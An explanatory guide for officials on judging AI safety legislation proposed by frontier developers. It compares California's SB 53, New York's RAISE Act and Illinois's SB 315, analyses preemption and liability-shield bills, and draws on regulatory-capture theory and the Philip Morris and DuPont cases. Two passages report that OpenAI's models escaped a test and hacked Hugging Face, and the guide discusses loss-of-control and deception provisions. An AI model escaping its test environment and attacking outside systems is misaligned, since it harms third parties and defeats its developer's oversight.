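# How to evaluate AI safety rules proposed by the companies they would regulate

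## What a company-proposed safety regime is

A company-proposed safety regime is a set of safety rules that would bind the company that designs, drafts or funds them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the proposals come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies have published safety policies, signed pledges, lobbied for and against state laws and, by 2026, written their own legislation. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI emailed some congressional offices asking members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

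Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries that did much the same. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, which have no legal force. American film studios, for example, have rated their own films since 1968, and no federal law requires them to submit a film for rating. Under co-regulation, the industry writes or administers part of the rules, and the state sets goals, checks results or can punish violations. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the stockbrokers' own body, fines its members under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve.

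Preemption happens when a higher government's law cancels or blocks the laws of lower governments. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars American states from regulating air fares. In AI, the dispute is mostly over whether federal law should displace state law, though California and Illinois also used their AI laws to stop cities and counties from writing their own.

A safe harbor shields a company from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. Under a 1998 US copyright law, a website that promptly takes down infringing uploads generally owes no damages for what its users copied. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which came before the legislature in February 2026 as SB 3444, would create a safe harbor for AI developers. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency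 report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions could not be held liable for such harms on the basis of ordinary carelessness, the usual ground for suing over an accident.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railroads, but by the middle of the twentieth century the commission was approving freight rates that the carriers had agreed on among themselves. This can happen gradually, and without bribery, when an agency relies on an industry for its information.

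### Why officials need the companies, and why that is awkward

AI regulators rely on the industry for information. Anthropic's *Policy*, a web page of the company's positions, claims "a front-row seat" to the technology. The claim is fair, because a developer's staff work with a model before anyone outside can, and some of the risk arises while the model is still in internal use. Legislators have already drawn heavily on what the companies know. California's AI safety law centers on a published document in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. In its opening findings, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. Three state laws now rest on this idea, which an official would have missed by refusing on principle to read anything a company drafted.

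The trouble is that the same companies pay for the rules, in delayed launches, audit fees and damages. Their knowledge also tells them which duties are cheap. A developer that already publishes a safety document can offer to make publication compulsory, and the offer will look like a concession while changing very little in its own conduct. (It may still change a laggard's conduct. The California lawmakers also found that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient", which was their reason for making it mandatory.)

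Tech companies have pushed both to weaken and to strengthen California's AI safety law, SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed, and that safety and liability provisions were dropped. OpenAI opposed the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that in August OpenAI asked California to make the law stronger. The company may have learned something from the hack, or it may have expected a harsher law and preferred to help write it. Either motive could lead to good or bad amendments, so an official has to judge the text of what the company proposes.

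Anthropic writes that a technology moving this fast "should not be governed by the industry alone". Few people in the debate would disagree, but the statement does not specify what share of the rules the companies should write.

### Four kinds of proposal

AI proposals come in four kinds, which differ mostly in who can enforce them.

Voluntary commitments are not legally binding. The current example is a framework that the White House set up by executive order in June 2026, under which certain frontier developers share models with the federal government before release so that it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the framework as voluntary, like the commitments that the White House collected from AI companies in 2023. Although the government issued it, it depends on the companies' consent in the same way. As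 of September 2026, the White House had shown an outline to a handful of technology companies but published no specifics, so outsiders could not check whether companies were keeping their commitments. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates had asked for the framework's release and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it.

A company safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's own written policy on dangerous capabilities. It covers what the developer tests for, which results would concern it, and what protections it would then apply. Without a law behind it, a framework is self-regulation, because the company can rewrite it at will. State laws have moved these frameworks some way toward co-regulation, because California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the company still writes the content.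 California law lists the topics a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model counts as potentially catastrophic, and lets the developer set those thresholds. A developer can loosen them without anyone's permission, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

Draft bills go further, since a legislature can enact them nearly as written. Anthropic has published a policy outline called the Advanced AI Framework and has circulated its own federal bill in Congress. It helps to check who wrote a bill before testing it for self-interest, because many AI bills come from legislators. One example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026.

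A company can take its proposal to voters through a ballot measure or a public campaign, as OpenAI did when it backed a California measure on children's use of chatbots. Mistakes in a law passed this way are hard to fix. Under California's constitution, the legislature needs voters' approval to amend a statute they passed, unless the measure itself allows amendment without it.

### The state laws already in place

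Most of these proposals would copy, soften or replace three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in its summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), that the three use "the same core regulatory template". One description therefore covers most of their content.

All three apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single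 incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report "critical safety incidents". It can be fined for false or misleading statements about any of this. The laws differ as follows. The Illinois start dates come from the engrossed bill, the version that one chamber passes to the other.

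| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's signature | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Company filings January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
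| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

As of early December 2026, only California's law is fully in force. California has added to it with two bills signed by Governor Gavin Newsom. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

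Illinois added an audit to the template, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor checks compliance, including whether the developer followed the framework it wrote. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also have auditors judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

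The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments she negotiated brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the ban. New York did keep a standing office that can write further rules, which California lacks.

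None of the three laws gives a state stop power, the legal authority to block, suspend or restrict a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers only ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, defends the emphasis on disclosure as the right start for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". The speed of change is a reasonable argument for letting companies fill in the details, but a weaker one for leaving states unable to stop a model if those details prove inadequate.

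The hack of Hugging Face exposed another gap in SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover it, and the statute's definitions suggest why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers usually don't have to report a break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

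Requiring companies to publish safety information gives outsiders something to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before the law, such a lapse would only have embarrassed the company.

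Congress may override much of this. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, probably including all three. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft of September 2026 would also override state AI laws, but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal proposal can therefore be stronger than the state laws on one point and still leave the public with less protection overall.

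### Six questions to ask of a proposal

An official evaluating a proposal needs to ask six questions about it, preferably in this order, because some answers depend on others. For example, no one can tell what a company gains from a bill without knowing which laws and lawsuits the bill would displace. The official should have answers to all six before negotiating the terms or how much of the drafting to leave to the company.

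1. What would the proposal replace? The right comparison is with the baseline, meaning the law, lawsuits and likely future legislation that would exist if nobody adopted the proposal. Comparing it with no rules at all flatters almost any bill.
2. Who gains from the rule? A duty that costs a large developer little may weigh heavily on a smaller rival.
3. Does the safeguard act on the source of the harm? Some measures change the product or the way a company builds it, and others only tell users to be careful.
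4. How did similar regimes turn out? Other industries have written their own safety rules, and researchers have measured some of the results.
5. Who inspects, and who punishes? The answer may be a state agency, the company itself or an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a company's models or audits its safety practices.
6. What has the company already done at its own cost? A launch that it delayed before any law required the delay is better evidence of its intentions than a policy paper.

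## First step: find out what the proposal would replace

An official should list what is already in place before reading the company's proposal closely. The list should start with existing legal duties and the body that enforces each one. For a frontier developer in the United States, these duties come mainly from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The list should then cover rights to sue, which are easy to miss because the AI safety statutes don't create any. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that only a state's attorney general can enforce these three laws. Someone hurt through the misuse of a model therefore has to rely on ordinary injury law, such as negligence or product liability. A proposal that blocks those claims can take away victims' main route to compensation even if it leaves every AI safety statute unchanged.

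Pending bills belong on the list too, though most of them will fail. In the spring of 2026 the Illinois Senate had several competing AI bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) covered lawsuits over defective designs and missing warnings. Another bill, *SB3312* (2026), would have required published safety frameworks and incident reports, with fines for noncompliance. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, but it still belonged on the list, because SB 315, a bill with the same name and much the same duties, became law in July.

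The last item is the legislature's power to act later. It has no bill number and no text, so people tend to leave it out. It may be worth more than everything else on the list because the field changes so fast.

The official can then go through the proposal and mark each item as added, copied, weakened or removed. Copied duties need a second look because a federal bill can repeat a state duty word for word and still change who enforces it, how large the fine is or when the duty expires.

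### Federal minimums and maximums

A federal minimum, often called a floor, leaves states free to require more. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and most states require a higher one. A federal maximum, or ceiling, stops states from going further. Federal fuel-economy law, for example, bars states from setting their own standards.

A federal minimum can only add to the protections states already have. A federal maximum adds protection in states that had little, but it removes protection in states that had more and stops every state from passing stricter rules while it is in effect.

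The difference often comes down to a few words in the preemption clause. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares several wordings. A clause covering state laws "relating to" a subject is very broad, because it includes any law connected to that subject. The federal anti-spam law is much narrower, covering only state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. For clauses between these two in breadth, courts tend to look at what a state law does in practice. For example, Congress had barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California banned the sale of meat from pigs it considered inhumanely treated. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. So a state probably can't save an AI law from preemption by rewording it.

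### Why companies offer rules early

Companies often restrain themselves before any law makes them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) explains this with a model of pollution control. Companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. The companies then produce and sell under whatever rules result.

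Campaigning is expensive, because people have to study the issue, find one another and lobby. Let v be the value to the public of the voluntary measure, w the value of the law that a campaign would win, and c the cost of the campaign. The public stays at home if

v ≥ w − c

If the law would be worth 100 and the campaign for it would cost 30, the companies can prevent the campaign by offering a voluntary measure worth about 70. They pay for the smaller measure and save on lobbying. In the full model, they have to offer somewhat more, because a voluntary clean-up also improves what a campaign could win.

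How much companies offer voluntarily depends on how easily the public can organize to demand a law. If the public can't organize at all, companies have no reason to offer anything. They may also offer nothing when organizing is very easy, because only a measure nearly as strict as the law would satisfy anyone.

Maxwell and his coauthors tested the idea on American factories, which had to report their toxic releases starting in 1987. Releases of seventeen chemicals that the researchers describe as unregulated fell by 40 percent in five years. States with more conservation group members per head had lower releases per dollar of output. This fits the theory, but there are no comparable figures from before 1987, so some of the decline may already have been under way.

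In the model, the public gains from such an offer as long as the voluntary measure doesn't weaken the public's threat to seek a law. People could still have campaigned, starting from a cleaner industry than before, so if they chose not to, they must have preferred the offer to a campaign. As Lyon wrote in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), citizens "retain the option" to press for more. The argument also assumes that companies can't back out, for instance because they have built the cleaner process into the factory. A safety framework that a developer can rewrite at will doesn't meet that assumption.

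A federal maximum violates the condition because it takes away the states' option to legislate. The theory therefore gives some reason to be reassured by a voluntary pledge or a legal minimum, but not by a maximum, even one with identical safety duties.

In a later model, from Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), self-regulation saves administrative expense but causes delay. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) notes that the benefits also depend on the company's effort being genuine.

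The public in these models calculates carefully, but real people may lose interest once a company seems to be dealing with the problem. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports survey experiments with voters, government officials and environmental activists recruited through Audubon, a bird conservation group. When presented with fairly modest voluntary environmental programs by companies, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

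Activists and officials reacted in the same direction as voters, which is worrying because they presumably know more about the subject. Still, these were survey answers about the environment, and AI has not followed the pattern neatly, since California went on to require the safety documents that developers were already publishing. As a simple precaution, an official can write down what rule the problem seems to need before the company presents its own.

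### Illinois SB 3444

OpenAI backed SB 3444, the safe harbor bill for "critical harms", and Anthropic opposed it. The Illinois General Assembly's text defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to be caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would therefore have shielded a careless developer from lawsuits over critical harms, while victims of smaller harms could still have sued.

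The conditions were light. A developer had to follow its published safety protocol only until it released the model, though it would still lose the shield if it acted recklessly afterwards. It could skip the protocol and the transparency report for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already worked voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing center. These companies may therefore already have been close to qualifying.

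Compared with the law in February 2026, the bill added an incentive to publish. This had some value for smaller frontier developers, because California's law exempts them from its heavier duties. For OpenAI, it mostly duplicated what California already required. The bill also ruled out lawsuits over the worst outcomes a model could cause if they were based on carelessness, and any based on strict liability (liability without fault).

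OpenAI told Wired that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. In testimony reported by Quartz (2026), OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer also warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. To limit that patchwork, the bill would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it, and compliance with another state's similar law would have counted as compliance with the bill.

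*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's protection, which didn't cover intentional or reckless harm. Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Two law professors were closer to Anthropic's view. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the publication duty "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection.

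SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Six weeks later the governor signed SB 315, which requires publication and an outside audit without giving developers a liability shield in return. SB 3444 had looked like a modest transparency law when compared with having no rules, but it would have been a bad bargain for the public compared with the law Illinois enacted.

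### The Great American AI Act draft

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 is harder to judge because it adds a lot. It did not come from a company, but it offers federal safety duties in exchange for limits on state law, the trade that companies have asked for. The table compares it with the state laws, based on Bullock, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

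| Subject | State law | June 2026 draft | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required in three states | Nearly the same wording, plus federal power to set minimum quality | Copied, with an addition |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Every six months, by federally licensed auditors | Added |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent risks | Weakened for most incidents in New York and Illinois |
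| Largest fine | $1 million per violation, $3 million for repeats in two states | $1 million per day | Added |
| Duration | No fixed end | Framework and audit duties end after three years | Weakened |
| Training-data summaries | California's AB 2013 | State law preempted | Removed |
| Future state laws on model development | Allowed | Blocked for three years | Removed |

The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which would license the auditors. Bullock, who works on AI risk and law, thinks the most valuable addition is the capacity to write detailed rules. Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its auditor under vague professional standards, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. Federal conflict-of-interest rules and revocable licenses might prevent that. Federal minimum standards could also deal with frameworks like the one from Elon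 Musk's xAI, which Bullock describes as bare-bones, satisfying California's law while revealing little.

Commentators disagree about how much the draft would remove. Its definition of model "development" includes setting training objectives and fine-tuning before release. Some think the freeze would affect only the three frontier safety laws. Bullock thinks courts would read the freeze more broadly and would almost certainly strike down parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. DLA Piper expects laws on companion chatbots to survive, because the draft exempts what happens after deployment. Bullock is less sure, because a company may have to change how it trains its model to obey some of those laws.

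### The case for one national rule

The companies have serious reasons for wanting a maximum. A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere. It can't easily make one version for Texas and another for New York, so a state rule about training becomes a national rule, written by legislators whom most Americans can't vote for. If two states make incompatible demands, the developer may have to withdraw from one of them. Even compatible laws bring separate definitions, forms, deadlines and audits, which may occupy people who would otherwise be testing models. States also have far less expertise than the federal government in weapons and national security. The draft's sponsors say, "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," and residents of a state with no law do depend on whatever other states have passed.

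A federal minimum would help those residents but would not give developers a single set of rules, because every state could still add its own. A company can therefore want a federal maximum without wanting weak rules.

For frontier safety, though, the burden of complying with different state laws is still fairly light. The three state laws share a template, and a developer that met the shortest deadline and hired an auditor would satisfy most of their requirements. Most of the serious conflicts between state laws have been predicted but have not yet occurred. States can also reduce conflicts without Congress by accepting compliance with one another's laws, as SB 3444 would have done.

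Bullock's case against the draft also rests on a prediction. He calls its safety rules the best federal framework yet proposed, but judges the draft "net-negative" overall because it would prevent laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects risks to grow and bills that were politically impossible in 2026 to become possible. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint to Roll Call, saying that the draft turns the current floor into a ceiling.

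The record moderately supports this prediction. Three states have passed frontier laws since September 2025, and California has since gone further with SB 813, which covers independent assessment of new models. The freeze would probably block laws of this kind. But strong state bills are sometimes weakened, as when New York's governor negotiated away a ban on releasing dangerous models. The freeze's time limit also helps less than it seems to, because the federal duties would expire at the same time and Congress could renew the freeze without them.

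Rejecting the draft also has a downside. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock points out that officials improvised this with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. More episodes like this are part of what to expect without a federal law.

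Bullock would accept a narrower trade, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports displace only state rules on those same subjects. Congress has shown little support for a broad freeze on its own. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze from a budget bill. An official can find out how much preemption a company wants by asking which state laws it needs Congress to override. If the company names only the three frontier safety laws, it should accept an amendment that limits preemption to them.

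## Second step: work out who gains from the rule

Companies sometimes lobby for rules that will cost them money. The economist Bruce Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he noticed this in the late 1970s, when he reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected businesses to want the expensive ones gone, but some business representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

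Yandle's explanation is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them because their legal competition has to shut for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have the money to help those politicians stay in office. In a 1999 follow-up article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that bootleggers care mostly about the details of the law. They would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, since Sunday drinkers are their customers.

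Yandle's best environmental example is the 1977 Clean Air Act. A new coal-fired power plant could have cut its sulfur emissions by burning low-sulfur coal from the western states. The law instead required every new coal plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulfur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. This removed much of western coal's advantage. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal celebrated, as did most environmental groups, while electricity customers paid for the scrubbers.

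Yandle built on George Stigler, whose 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* treated regulation as something that industries seek and politicians supply. A few companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars. Stigler's theory helped predict which groups would get their way. Yandle added that these groups usually need a moral argument as well as money.

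### How a costly rule can pay

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit even when its own costs go up. If its rivals' costs go up by more, they may have to raise their prices or sell less, and the market price rises. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a company's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $3. The company earns $2 more on every unit it sells, though it may sell somewhat fewer.

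Safety rules can have this effect because many of their costs are fixed. Suppose that audits, lawyers and reports cost every AI developer $5 million a year, whatever its size:

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% |
| $20 million, if the law exempts it | 0% |

Exempting small companies therefore removes the most obvious problem. The heavier duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws start at $500 million in revenue, so the smallest developers would not pay this cost. A company just above that threshold would still pay twenty times as large a share of its revenue as a company with $10 billion.

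A company can also gain in ways that an estimate of compliance costs omits. Preemption can free it from a stricter state law, and a liability shield, like the one in Illinois SB 3444, can save it from paying damages. A rule that permits competitors to coordinate, which antitrust law normally forbids, could let the leading companies slow an expensive race.

Some rules exclude a type of rival. Open-weight developers publish their models' numerical parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. If a rule required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, a company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply, but an open-weight developer could not. A ban on models from certain countries would similarly exclude foreign competitors. Either restriction might still be justified, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have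 downloaded it. But an official should know which companies would be left in the market.

Finally, a company may want the reputation that comes with regulation.

### Philip Morris asks for regulation

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and four other manufacturers sued. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this authority. Philip Morris soon began asking Congress to regulate tobacco.

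The change was less sudden than it looked. In 1999, while the lawsuit was still running, an internal presentation already recommended working with regulators on questions such as how to measure harm reduction, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*. In *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone traced what happened next through about 3,000 company documents, which became public after a legal settlement with 46 states.

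Philip Morris said publicly that it wanted predictable rules, after testing possible explanations on twelve focus groups, which found business motives more believable than moral ones. In March 2001, Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, gave the board a larger reason: regulation would help the company become a normal, legitimate corporation in the public's eyes. The company's polling supported this. When people learned that Philip Morris favored FDA regulation, the share with an unfavorable view of the company fell from 50 to 35 percent.

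Philip Morris also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would give it better terms than a later Democratic one. Its strategy resembles the early offer in the model by Maxwell and his coauthors, except that Philip Morris offered a law instead of voluntary restraint.

Philip Morris's lawyers drafted model legislation, and the company gave members of Congress language for their bills. The policy paper it published left out one of its main demands, which was to keep the preemption clause in a 1965 law. The clause barred states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had interpreted it as blocking some injury lawsuits too. When Senator Bill Frist's staff drafted a bill that would have repealed the clause, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told them that Philip Morris would do "everything in our power to kill this bill".

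Philip Morris tried to hide its support for the bills it preferred. Parrish told the Washington Post in June 2001 that the company did not back a House bill by Representative Tom Davis. Yet its public relations firm appears to have written talking points, a letter to colleagues and an op-ed for Davis to use. Other tobacco companies opposed the legislation, and a Philip Morris lawyer told one representative that this was useful because it would keep the effort from looking "pro-tobacco". So when competitors oppose a bill that a company supports, that doesn't prove the bill is tough.

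The main health groups objected to the Davis bill. In 2004 Philip Morris joined several of them, including the American Cancer Society and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in supporting a different bill. The coalition was much like Yandle's, though uncomfortable. After that bill failed, a company executive boasted of having "partnered" with the health groups, and they demanded that the company stop using the word.

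McDaniel and Malone thought regulation might do more for the company's image than for public health. In the company's own polling, 63 percent of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. In a news release from UCSF (2005), the researchers' university, Malone urged caution about any FDA bill that the world's largest tobacco company found palatable.

Congress tried again in 2007. According to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*, lobbyists for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, were circulating summaries of the bill before its sponsors had introduced it. Altria supported the bill, which President Barack Obama signed in June 2009, but the company did not get everything it had asked for in 2001.

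| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| State powers | Keep the 1965 preemption clause | Kept the bar on state warning labels, but let states limit when and where cigarette ads appear |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | FDA can reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
| Taste | No changes that make cigarettes unappealing | No such protection |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Pictures and text on half of the front and back |
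| "Light" labels | Keep them | Banned |
| Claims of reduced risk | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population as well |

The law did give Philip Morris, the market leader, some protection. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without FDA review, while newer products needed the agency's authorization. Limits on advertising also made it harder for a new brand to challenge Marlboro, and opponents nicknamed the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris had about half of the American cigarette market in both 2009 and 2019. The law may have helped it keep that share, but there is no sign that the share grew.

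The effect on health is also hard to isolate. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 12 percent in 2021, but smoking had been declining for decades, the federal cigarette tax rose by about 62 cents a pack in 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. The FDA made little use of its strongest powers. In the law's first fifteen years, the agency neither limited nicotine nor banned menthol cigarettes, and lawsuits by tobacco companies kept the picture warnings off the packs. Still, the health groups won a much stronger text than Philip Morris first offered, partly because they refused to support that offer.

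### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont also stood to gain from a rule it supported, and this time the public benefited greatly too. The company was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted regulation for about a decade, then supported international limits in 1986. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year, and in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

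The substitutes cost more, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were cheap and legal. Restrictions created a market that DuPont, with its large research program, was well placed to supply. Historians disagree about how much this opportunity and the growing scientific evidence each influenced the company.

The treaty worked, whatever the motive was. Countries have phased out nearly all of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. However, some of the main substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to restrict in 2016.

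DuPont's gain depended on removing the harmful product from the market, including its own, whereas Philip Morris wanted to go on selling cigarettes. The Montreal Protocol also let governments tighten the limits as they learned more, which they did as early as 1990. DuPont could therefore help start the process but couldn't control how strict the limits became.

### How AI companies influence policy

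Yandle has applied his theory to AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason, Yandle argued that OpenAI could benefit by helping to set standards for everyone else. He added that Microsoft and Google soon made their own appeals. He acknowledged that Altman's request "may well be altruistic—who can know?"

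Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with people who followed AI policy closely. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industries influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

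The most common answer, given in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. For example, a company can publish a voluntary safety policy that legislators then take as their starting point. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research came up in 10. Nine interviewees mentioned companies' control of information, including what they disclose about their models.

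Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it would spend little extra while its competitors had to catch up.

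Seventeen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and the list of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before California, New York or Illinois had passed a frontier law, and most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at that point. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, so successfully lobbying for a good law doesn't count as capture.

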